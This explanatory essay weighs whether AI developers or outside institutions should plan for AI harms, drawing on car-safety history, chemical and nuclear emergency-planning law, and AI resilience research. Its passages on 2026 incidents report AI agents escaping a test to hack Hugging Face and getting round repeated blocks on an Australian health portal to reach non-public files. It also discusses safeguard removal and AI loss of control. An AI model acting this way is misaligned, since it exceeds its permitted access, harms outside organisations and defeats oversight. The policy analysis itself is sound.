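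But the learning took a long time. Massachusetts and Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903, and South Dakota, the last state to do so, waited until 1954. Britain also introduced licences in 1903 but did not require new drivers to pass a test until 1935, by which time more than 7,000 people a year were dying on its roads. Ford offered American buyers seat belts as an option in 1956, but few paid for them. Three years later a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, designed the modern three-point belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use it. The federal government required belts in new cars from 1968. New York became the first state to make adults wear them, at the end of 1984.

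By 1966 motor vehicles had killed about 1.5 million Americans. Better seat belts would have saved only some of them, but the US road safety agency has estimated that seat belts now save around 15,000 lives a year.

Most of the pressure for safer cars came from outside the industry. Doctors campaigned for safer interiors, and Wisconsin required front belts before the federal government did. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked how manufacturers designed their cars. General Motors had investigators look into Nader's private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. Congress passed a car safety law that year with no votes against it.

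So the history of cars supports Lehane's claim that people learn from use, but undermines the idea that builders can leave safety to others, because society adapted in large part by forcing builders to change the product. Cars also meet Wildavsky's condition unusually well. A crash kills a few people and can't copy itself, and next year's model can be better. Even so, a great many people died during the half century that learning took.

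### Who gets the blame

Builders who tell society to adapt may mean that customers and bystanders should be more careful. The car industry took this position early on. In 1923, according to the historian Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic*, some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring devices to stop cars from exceeding 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motorists' clubs campaigned against the proposal and defeated it. Motoring groups then promoted the idea that jaywalking was an offence, which made it easier to blame pedestrians for their own deaths.

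In 1984, the US government ordered car manufacturers to fit automatic protection, such as airbags, but promised to drop the order if states containing two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. The manufacturers then paid for a national campaign for belt laws. Those laws saved many lives. They would also have spared the companies an expensive change to their cars, but too few states met the government's terms.

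Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, accuse AI companies of shifting responsibility in a similar way. They cite research in which AI assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, and contrast it with OpenAI's remedy, a line telling ChatGPT users to check important information. Companies that sell AI companions remind teenagers that the companion isn't a real person. Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can get the product so easily if it is misleading enough to need a warning. They see the same shift in discussions of energy, where people work out the cost of saying "thank you" to a chatbot instead of asking how companies power their data centres.

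Maitra and colleagues think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases that an AI had invented. But they also argue that public debate has limited room, so talk of personal responsibility tends to crowd out talk of regulation. American car safety is a partial counterexample. Drivers got seat belt laws, and manufacturers still had to fit automatic protection because the government kept up its threat to regulate.

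The criticism counts against anyone who relies on warning labels, but much less against people who want society to build strong institutions, as one of OpenAI's founders does.

### How much time society has

Wojciech Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and now writes for the OpenAI Foundation, which funds outside groups working on AI's effects. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he argues that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe". Fire burned cities until people created building codes, hydrants and fire brigades. Electricity killed workers and bystanders after Thomas Edison's first New York power station opened in 1882, and some cities debated giving it up. People then introduced circuit breakers, a national electrical code and Underwriters Laboratories, an independent body that tests equipment. An engineer founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 while working with fire insurers,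 outsiders who stood to lose money from every fire.

Zaremba also says the early OpenAI team believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of getting a model to do what people intend. They now think alignment is only one part of the job. He still counts model safety among his four priorities, alongside defences against engineered diseases, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so he isn't arguing that builders should only build.

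His essay contains the main objection to his own comparison. He says society took millennia to make fire safe and decades to do the same for electricity, but will have only years for AI. He concludes that people must build the protections alongside the technology. This differs considerably from learning through mistakes, because somebody has to decide what to protect before the damage occurs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society has more time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the slow spread of those products through society. They argue that the effects, good and bad, come mostly from use, and that safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes are costly. They looked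 at about 50 ways organisations use software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Hospitals that adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

They therefore favour resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They also place many defences outside the model, such as email filters, because a model can't tell a marketer's request from a fraudster's. They are sceptical about planning for dangers that nobody can yet describe. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, their work implies that safety laws passed now against a future superhuman AI would aim at the wrong targets.

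Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critics belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself between 2027 and 2035 and then to advance extremely quickly. The group replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals buy software slowly, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already consulting ChatGPT on clinical decisions, often without involving the hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also has support, since 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

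Both figures can be right, because one counts people and the other counts time. Neither measures the danger very well, since a criminal who uses AI to attack a water company doesn't have to wait for the average office to adopt it.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly an AI can learn a dangerous job. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each step onto busier roads had to wait until the previous one looked safe. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the task itself doesn't make learning slow. This only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. Governments accept a short test from a teenager because they have a century of experience with human drivers, and they have much less with new machines.

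Events in 2026 were evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that risk arises mainly when people put AI to use. OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Slow adoption can't protect people from a model that causes harm before its release, but it still gives society time to deal with many other problems, including most of those in hospitals, courts and schools.

### Those who expect no catastrophe

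Some prominent builders and investors think adaptation will be enough because they don't believe the worst predictions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that language models understand too little of the physical world to reach human intelligence. He also says that humans acquired their wish to dominate through evolution, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. He expects engineers to build goals and limits into smarter machines and improve them step by step, much as they made jet engines reliable. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported a hacking campaign that relied heavily on its model, LeCun accused people of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence.

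The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in 2023. He described AI as code that people own and control, with no more will to kill than a toaster has. He also thought that some companies were using other people's sincere fears of AI to seek protection from competitors. That year he called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, apply the phrase to writers who expect AI to remove the failings of human institutions. Anyone who expects that has little reason to fund the testing bodies and public services that Zaremba thinks society needs.

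David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, gave two reasons in 2025 for letting builders build while society adapts. In August he said that predictions of a sudden leap to superhuman AI had been wrong, because several companies were competing closely and none had pulled away. In October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would hurt smaller companies.

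The accusation about motives may be fair in some cases, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. It also applies to the other side, because investors in AI companies gain from lighter rules. The arguments about will and domination are narrower than their proponents suggest. They address whether an AI would turn against people on its own account, but not the risk that a person will use one to attack a hospital. An AI agent can also do damage without wanting power. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test harmed another company, whatever their goals were.

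LeCun's and Sacks's doubts about sudden leaps are more serious, because a gradual advance gives society more chances to learn. But the government that Sacks advises became more cautious in 2026, when it signed the September accord with six AI companies.

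## The case that outside parties need their own plans

The companies that signed the September accord promised to control their own models. Some people think governments, hospitals, banks and towns should meanwhile write plans that work whether or not the companies succeed. Like Wildavsky and Zaremba, they value resilience, and like Zaremba, they want to build it before damage occurs.

Their argument has four premises:

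1. Builders may dismiss the risk.
2. A good plan can still fail.
3. Other builders may have no plan.
4. Some harms lie beyond any builder's reach.

Any one of these would leave some harm for outsiders to deal with, so the argument needs only one of them. It also depends on the easily overlooked assumption that outsiders' preparations would reduce the harm.

### Builders who dismiss the risk

Some builders dismiss the risk. The seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, concluded that the leaders of the French company Mistral consistently downplay the dangers of the most capable models and at times dismiss them. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it may judge such companies harshly. A company that doesn't believe in a danger has little reason to test for it, so outsiders can't rely on it for a warning.

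Most of the leading companies admit the danger in their safety frameworks. The reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses companies of racing ahead "despite acknowledging the great risks". Much of the industry therefore doesn't dismiss the danger, and any one company that does could stop after a change of management.

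The premise that builders may dismiss risks supports outside checks as much as it supports outside plans. Instead of writing its own plan, a government that thought Mistral was complacent could require the company to test its models. Governments can dismiss risks too, in which case they won't write plans either.

### What good intentions can't fix

Even if every builder took the risks seriously and did its best, the other three premises would still hold, though the one about builders without plans would be weaker.

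A developer's plans can fail even when the developer is careful. Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams with a copy of a model's parameters can cheaply remove its safeguards, and that cleverly worded prompts can get around the safeguards of models that stay on the developer's servers. Models also leak. In 2023, a copy of Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request. Even a very good safeguard will let some misuse through if enough people attack it. If a developer stopped 99% of 2,000 serious attempts in a year, 20 would succeed.

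An incident in Australia shows how long a builder can take to tell an outside party about a failure. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal model research public spending on medicines. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent got round repeated blocks on a government website for Medicare statistics and reached files that were not public. OpenAI noticed during a review in August. On 10 September, 84 days after the agent first got in, it emailed the agency's public mailbox, which staff checked once a day. The agency took another five days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

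The breach supports the premise because OpenAI did not intend it. The delay after August is weaker evidence, because a more careful company would have written sooner. The prime minister said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had accepted that the company's procedures were not good enough. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems also missed the intrusion. If they had caught it on 18 June, the date of OpenAI's email would have mattered much less.

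The premise about other builders would be false if "conscientious" simply meant having a plan. Many builders do not have one now. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, three of China's main developers, and told Mistral to publish one. If these builders all had good intentions, they would probably each write some kind of plan. But a team of ten may not have the staff to test for dangerous abilities, and such teams can afford to build more each year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

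Conscientious builders can also disagree. Mistral has released some models without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation. Another company could consider that reckless, and neither would be acting in bad faith.

The premise that some harms are beyond any builder's control depends least on how anyone behaves. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some risks emerge only when a model interacts with other systems in society, or through cascades that no developer controls. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds harms that cross borders, where a system is legal in one country and illegal in another. A simple example is the "liar's dividend". Once voters know that AI can fake a recording, a politician caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. No AI company was involved in the recording, so none can withdraw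 a product or fix a fault.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a slower harm of this kind. Companies, ministries and armies might each hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, and later find that only other AI systems can check the results. People could then lose the ability to oversee decisions that matter to them, even if every product worked as advertised.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

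If some harm will get past the builders, outsiders need a way to decide how to respond. Bernardi and colleagues trace a harm through five steps. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Safeguards and release decisions act on the first two steps. Societal adaptation acts on the last three, without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

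Outside parties can intervene at three points. They can avoid harm by making a dangerous use of the technology harder or more costly, defend against it by making that use less likely to succeed, and remedy it by limiting the damage if it does succeed.

One of the paper's examples is election manipulation. Suppose somebody uses AI to fake a recording of a candidate three days before a vote and spreads it through thousands of false accounts. The first harm is that voters believe the recording. The wider damage is an election result that does not reflect what voters wanted, and perhaps unrest.

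To prevent this, a parliament can make such election interference a crime and prosecute people visibly enough to deter others. Social media platforms can require some proof that a human is opening an account. This check may do more than criminal law against a foreign government, which will not worry much about breaking the law.

To protect voters from fake recordings, broadcasters and camera makers can attach a record of origin to genuine footage. Platforms can label or remove fakes and let users add corrections. Public campaigns can teach people to be wary of recordings, but outside plans can have side effects too, since wary voters are also more likely to believe a politician who falsely calls a real recording fake.

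An independent body can investigate openly to remedy the damage, and in extreme cases a court can order a new election. Bernardi and colleagues list Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia as countries that have rerun votes. In Malawi, judges annulled the 2019 presidential election after officials had altered tally sheets with correction fluid, and the opposition won the rerun. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court cancelled a presidential election between its two rounds, after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had won the first. Many Romanians thought the cancellation harmed democracy more than the campaign did. A country that wants this remedy needs to decide beforehand who may order a new vote and on what evidence.

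Almost none of these measures requires consent from the company whose model made the recording, and most would work just as well against a human impersonator. Some of the platforms are not clearly outside parties, since Google and Meta run social media services and also build AI.

Outside measures can also be more precise than a developer's safeguards. A developer that stops its model from discussing virology hinders terrorists, but also students and people who work on vaccines. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, argues that people who know who is using a system and what is at risk can curb a harmful use without restricting the beneficial ones.

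Bernardi and colleagues meant the examples to help people think of measures, and did not claim that any particular one is worth its cost. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Outsiders' preparations could plausibly reduce the harm from AI, as they have for fire and flood, but nobody has shown this for most of the measures on these lists.

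### The cycle of adaptation

A single list of measures soon goes out of date, so Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a cycle of three steps. People first identify and assess the risks, then develop and compare possible responses, and then carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. They use what they learn in the next round. In this account, a society's resilience is its capacity to keep repeating the cycle.

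In an early example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected AI to become good at finding software flaws, so they funded work to harden important systems before attackers had the tools. Information useful for such planning can come from any stage, including reports of very large training runs, tests before release, and records of how customers use a model and what goes wrong.

Builders hold much of this information, so outsiders may struggle to write a good plan without their help. In 2024 the British government's AI testing institute still lacked pre-release access to some leading models, partly because companies found it difficult to deal with such institutes in several countries at once. Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask companies to test with governments and to release models in stages, which gives others time to prepare.

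Societies can understand a danger and still take decades to act on it, as they did with smoking. Measures can stall because the people who must act haven't heard of them, because no institution has the money or skill to carry them out, or because several countries have to act together.

### The gap between the plans

Even good plans can fail when nobody has compared them. Bayer and the county both had emergency plans in 2008, but the shelter order still went out late because the information stayed inside the plant. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI governance has the same weakness. Company safety policies assume that their preventive measures will succeed, and include little about how the company would coordinate with others if those measures failed.

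The policies also treat each danger separately. Mengesha asks what would happen if a cyberattack disabled the safety systems of a biological laboratory, or if a model copied itself out of its developer's control but then failed to improve itself, so nobody could tell how serious the situation was. No company's policy contains a trigger for such cases, so the people involved would first discuss them seriously during the crisis.

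Mengesha partly blames the collective-action problem that also discourages companies from slowing down to make their models safer. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, since a published trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens their bargaining position with regulators. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. In experiments modelled on climate change, players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. Their cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes.

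Other fields have found ways around this problem. Governments have agreed on rules requiring them to report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a set time. Nuclear regulators share a scale for rating accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during one. For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry.

A public authority would run the registry. An independent panel of experts with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud computing companies, operators of power grids and similar infrastructure, and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them. Each plan would name the event that triggers action, the action, and the money and staff set aside for it. All plans would be dated and follow the same format.

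The registry's staff would then compare the plans. In one scenario, for example, a thief runs a stolen model on rented servers. The developer files a plan to alert the cloud company, and the cloud company files a plan to cut the thief off as soon as it receives a legal order. If no agency has filed a plan to seek that order, the staff can see the gap months before it matters. The scenarios could be public, but only the parties concerned and the authority would see the plans.

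Mengesha wants consequences for those who do not act. Companies could post a bond or take out an insurance instrument that they would lose if their declared trigger occurred and they did nothing. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts, while those with poor plans could face more audits.

A company that sets its trigger very high, or promises very little, is unlikely to forfeit its bond. The expert panel would have to mark such plans down, and companies would lobby it not to. A bond also does little to discipline a government agency, because the money would move from one public account to another.

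The other dangers Mengesha mentions include firms filing impressive plans they cannot carry out and officials mistaking a full registry for readiness. To counter these, Mengesha proposes holding regular drills and starting small, within one country or between two. A minimal version, which nobody has yet tried for AI, needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and tabletop exercises.

### Preparing without predicting

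The registry depends on someone choosing the right scenarios, and governments have chosen badly before. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the preparations did not anticipate people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios that once guided national preparedness involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities.

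Planners usually rank dangers by likelihood and damage and prepare for the worst ones. Britain's risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. Nobody can reliably quantify many AI risks, so this method tends to miss them.

Defence planners have used capability-based planning for decades. They look for abilities that would help in many possible futures rather than trying to pick the most likely one. Mengesha and colleagues adapt this method to AI in three steps.

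The planners first build a varied set of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. In each class they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This makes their choices visible, though other planners might choose different features.

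They then list abilities a government might need, each combining an action and a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. For every scenario, they ask whether each ability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how well it would work and how much it would harm others.

Finally, a government applies a rule that suits its aims. A cautious "no-regret" rule keeps abilities that would help at least partly without doing severe harm. A stricter rule keeps only those that could change the course of a crisis.

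In a pilot, getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the strict one. Under the strict rule, getting institutions moving qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model led with 32%. Coordination therefore helps a little in nearly every scenario but seldom ends a crisis. The team also rated thirteen abilities and judged that a government could not improvise twelve of them. It judged that some loss-of-control scenarios would require twelve of the thirteen at once.

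The evidence for these results is limited. The team rated only 13 of its 65 abilities, each at most twice, and used no outside panel. Mengesha and colleagues present the rankings as illustrations. The finding about improvisation is probably the most reliable, since a government can hardly create the legal power to shut down a data centre at short notice.

### Surviving one's own emergency measures

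Leaders who have the power to shut something down may not dare to use it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers cases in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. Governments might then have to switch off data centres, networks or, in the worst case, electricity. Supply chains depend on those networks, so shutting them down could cut off food and medicine.

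A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the damage it would do, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. If the shutdown would stop the threat completely, leaders should order it when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the threat would do $100 billion of damage and the shutdown would cost $10 billion. Leaders should act once they think the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If hospitals had backup power and towns had stores of food, the shutdown might cost only $4 billion, and leaders should act once the likelihood passes 4%. They would act on more false alarms, but each would cost less. With an AI that spreads quickly, the hours it takes for their estimate to rise from 4% to 10% could decide whether the shutdown works.

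Gruetzemacher calls this "resilience to containment measures" and puts food supply first, followed by medicines and power. Officials would also have to remove the rogue system before restoring the networks, or it could start again. Nobody can predict how long that would take, so a hospital needs more than a few days' fuel.

According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Some have prepared for smaller shocks. Finland stores grain, fuel and medicines for emergencies of any kind, and opened its stores during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such stores are a good investment even for a country that fears AI too much, because they also help in a war or an ice storm. Gruetzemacher also claims that a resilient society might deter an AI from trying to take control. This is more speculative, because it assumes the AI would weigh its chances much as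 a general would.

### Countries without the foundations

One objection to relying on resilience is that it favours rich countries, while every country bears the risk. Finland can stockpile supplies because it has money and competent officials. Many countries lack the engineers to restore a power grid quickly, hospitals with room for a surge of patients, or a contact at an AI company who will answer their calls. A company that publishes a model's parameters makes them available in Chad as well as in Switzerland, so strong defences in Switzerland don't make the release safe for Chad.

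Supporters of outside plans should accept much of this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern AI at its source, not replace them. It concerns open-weight models, where the temptation to rely on preparation is greatest. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* asks those who build resilience to consider where both the harms and the benefits fall.

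The objection counts against using rich countries' resilience to justify releasing dangerous models, but it doesn't show that poorer countries should go without plans. Poorer countries have the least influence over AI companies, so they have more reason to want measures that don't depend on those companies.

Some protections also work across borders. If the companies that make synthetic DNA all check their orders for dangerous sequences, they protect people in countries that have no laboratory. Software that detects cyberattacks is easy to copy, though a government that buys all its protection abroad may come to depend on the seller. Some fallbacks cost little. When a cyberattack knocked out the Vanuatu government's computers in November 2022, officials worked with pen and paper for weeks while Australian specialists helped rebuild the network.

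### When everyone is responsible

The other objection is that when builders, governments, banks and towns share a job, none of them may do it. Each can assume that another will act, and a builder may take less care because others have prepared, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the list of responsible parties to companies that deploy AI agents without training the underlying models. These companies decide how much an agent may do unsupervised, and they can design it so that others can respond more easily when it fails.

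Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates government departments, led a 2026 review of the country's ability to respond to emergencies. Yet Britain has no body responsible for working out what the government as a whole would need in an AI crisis.

Their answer is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis before it occurs, and to check whether that institution has working relationships with AI companies, their customers and foreign regulators. This would greatly weaken the objection, which applies far more when institutions share responsibility for an outcome than when each is responsible for particular tasks. At Institute, for example, the county, not Bayer, was responsible for the shelter order.

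Responsibility for the handover between tasks is harder to assign. In Australia, OpenAI had to report the breach and the agency had to pass the report on, but neither had arranged beforehand where such a message should go. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce, led by one department with help from five other bodies, to review how it responds to AI-related cyber incidents.

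## Laws that require two linked plans

Some governments settled by law who warns whom about chemical works and nuclear reactors, decades before OpenAI's email to the Australian agency. These laws required the operator to write one plan and the public authorities another, and specified what each side must tell the other.

People who favour this arrangement accept that builders are best placed to prevent accidents and outsiders need plans for the accidents that happen anyway. But they doubt that either side will reliably do its share without being required to. An operator gains little by preparing a town for an accident it never expects to have, and a town can't plan for a chemical it hasn't heard of. Some of these laws are about forty years old, so there is evidence of how they work. Much of their effect depends on what happens when one side doesn't write its plan.

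### One factory, two plans

On 10 July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, an extremely poisonous chemical. The company took more than a week to tell local officials what was in the cloud, and the officials began moving residents out only 16 days after the release. European governments agreed on a common law against such accidents in 1982. The current version is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III. It covers sites that hold dangerous substances, but excludes military sites and radiation hazards.

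For the sites with the largest stocks, the law sets out who does what:

1. The operator writes an internal emergency plan for the site itself, in consultation with its workers.
2. The operator gives the public authority the information it needs to plan for the area outside.
3. The authority writes an external plan within two years of receiving that information, and gives local people an early chance to comment.
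4. Each side reviews and tests its own plan at least every three years.

An annex to the law connects the two plans. The operator must name the person who will deal with the authority, and the authority must arrange how it will receive early warnings and help with the response on the site. In West Virginia in 2008, by contrast, the county depended for information on a guard at Bayer's gate who had orders to say little. The authority must also prepare for the accidents described in the operator's safety report, including any that could spread to a neighbouring plant. Both plans must provide for cleaning up the environment after an accident.

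The operator faces much stricter deadlines than the authority. A new plant must have its internal plan ready and hand over its information before it opens. The authority then has two years to prepare the external plan, so a plant can lawfully run for much of that time with no plan for its neighbours. The authority can also decide, if it gives reasons, that the safety report shows no need for an external plan.

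At the end of 2014, under the previous version of the law, about 88% of the sites with the largest stocks had an external plan, and 407 did not. Some of the 407 may have had exemptions. The government can stop a company from operating if it fails to supply its information. If an authority fails to write its plan, the plant keeps running, but the European Commission can take the country to court, and it won such a case against Spain in 2010.

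### A reactor needs its neighbours' plan

American nuclear law puts more pressure on the outside party. On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988), or NRC, which licenses American reactors, wrote that regulators had paid little attention to emergency planning before the accident. They had assumed that well-designed and well-run reactors were unlikely to need an emergency plan. Two days after the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, and well over 100,000 people went.

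In 1980 Congress and the NRC made emergency planning a condition of a licence. The current rule, *Emergency plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars the NRC from licensing a new reactor to operate unless it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiation emergency. The NRC judges the operator's plan for the site. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges the state and local plans for the area outside, and the NRC presumes FEMA's findings are correct unless someone proves otherwise. Both agencies use their joint handbook, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2015), known as NUREG-0654.

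The planners generally plan for two zones. Within about 10 miles of the reactor, people might have to leave or shelter from a passing radioactive cloud. Within about 50 miles, officials must be ready to keep contaminated food and water from reaching people.

The plans must meet 16 standards, many of which concern how they connect. The operator must use a standard scale of emergencies, so that officials know how serious a warning is without discussing it. The two sides must agree in advance on the content of warning messages. State and local plans must rely on the operator's information to decide the minimum first steps, and the operator must make room for state and local staff in its emergency centre. It must also estimate how long an evacuation would take. Everyone must take part in periodic exercises and correct the faults they reveal. A separate NRC rule requires operators to be able to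 notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency.

The rules are less strict once a reactor is running. If the NRC finds serious faults in emergency planning, the parties have about four months to correct them before the agency must decide whether to shut the reactor down. A comparable failure in the emergency cooling system would warrant an immediate shutdown. The NRC therefore treated planning as essential but less urgent than safety equipment, which is reasonable if accidents are rare and four months is a short time. The NRC can also allow some newer, small reactors to shrink their 10-mile zone to the edge of the site, in which case the standards for outside plans no longer apply.

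### Committees without a veto

Congress required two linked plans for chemicals but did not make a plant's right to operate depend on them. It acted after the Bhopal disaster of December 1984 and an August 1985 leak at the plant in Institute, West Virginia, that sent more than 100 people to hospital. The 1986 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, required every local emergency planning committee to write a plan within two years and review it every year.

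The plan must identify the dangerous sites, the roads and railways that carry the chemicals, and nearby places at extra risk, such as hospitals. It must also include methods for detecting a release, evacuation routes and a schedule of exercises. Companies must name a coordinator who takes part in the planning, report relevant changes, and promptly answer the committee's requests for information. They must notify the authorities immediately if more than a set amount of a listed chemical escapes.

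*Local Emergency Planning Committees*, a web page for rural Emmons County, North Dakota, reports more than 3,000 planning districts. Each committee brings together elected officials, police, firefighters, hospital staff, journalists, community groups and the companies themselves. This helps because the people who would have to act meet beforehand, but many of them do this work on top of another job.

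The law gives the committees little power and no guaranteed money. A committee may only recommend more resources, and the state commission that reads its plan may only recommend changes. The federal government can fine a company that withholds information, but the law does not penalise a committee that writes a bad plan or none. The plant can keep running either way. The county plan that failed to settle who was in command at Institute in 2008 was written under this system.

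### Shoreham

When a licence depends on outside plans, the outside party may refuse to write one. Suffolk County, New York, refused in 1983, and the dispute lasted six years.

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had built a reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island. It budgeted $75 million and eventually spent about $5.5 billion. Construction was well advanced when the 1980 rules took effect, so the company had to show that people could escape from a site it had chosen long before.

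The county cooperated at first, agreeing in 1981 to draft a plan for LILCO, which paid $150,000 and promised $95,000 more. In March 1982 the county returned the money because its lawyers feared the appearance of a conflict of interest, and it began a study at its own expense. The study cost about $600,000, according to Suffolk County (1983). In May, before the study was finished, LILCO sent the state two volumes of earlier material under the title "Suffolk County Radiological Emergency Response Plan", without the county's approval. County legislators called this "unwarranted and arrogant", and the state rejected the documents as deficient.

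The county's experts modelled radiation and traffic. They surveyed residents and asked school bus drivers and volunteer firefighters whether they would report for duty in an accident or go to their families first. The legislature held eight days of hearings on the resulting draft plan and sent members to Three Mile Island. It concluded that an evacuation could take 14 to 30 hours. Long Island is long and narrow with few main roads, so people east of the reactor would have to drive past it, possibly through the radioactive cloud. Any evacuation longer than ten hours would leave people stuck in traffic and heavily exposed to radiation. Staying indoors would not protect enough people either.

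In February 1983 the legislature rejected the draft and ended all planning because it thought any plan would falsely reassure residents. Six days later the county asked the NRC to end the licensing process, arguing that there was no local plan and never would be.

The geographical argument was serious, but it did not justify stopping all planning. If the reactor ran anyway, even a slow evacuation would go better with a plan than without one, so refusing to plan could protect residents only if it kept the reactor shut.

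LILCO then wrote its own plan for the outside area, relying mainly on its employees to run the response, including directing traffic. In February 1985 a state court ruled that a private company had no legal authority to carry out such a plan. Later that year an NRC licensing board refused the licence because the plan was inadequate without the county.

Federal agencies then scheduled a rehearsal for 13 February 1986, with federal staff playing the missing officials, and the county responded by making it a crime to play those roles. President Reagan had assured a Long Island congressman in 1984 that his administration did not favour overriding local objections to evacuation plans. In *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (1986), Roberts, a White House lawyer who later became Chief Justice, advised that this assurance did not prevent the government from going to court. He argued that the county was resisting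 any plan and any test, rather than objecting to faults in a particular plan. Three days before the rehearsal, a federal court struck down the county's law (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

In July 1986 the NRC overruled its licensing board. It reasoned that in a real accident, state and county officials would do their best to protect people and would use LILCO's plan because it was better than nothing. This reasoning became known as the realism doctrine. Suffolk County (1987) replied that it would "under no circumstances" follow the company's plan. The NRC proposed to write the doctrine into its rules, received about 11,500 individual letters about it, and adopted it late in 1987.

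The NRC was probably right that officials would not stand by during an accident, but it is less likely that they would have carried out LILCO's plan well. The 16 standards exist because people respond better after training and rehearsal, and the county's officials would have had neither. The NRC conceded that a company plan was unlikely to protect people as well as one with full state and local participation. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988), the First Circuit upheld the rule and thought it common sense that officials would follow the only plan there was. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, had objected that the rule also assumed local governments had the resources to follow the plan. The court did not read that assumption into the rule, so it did not decide whether they had the resources.

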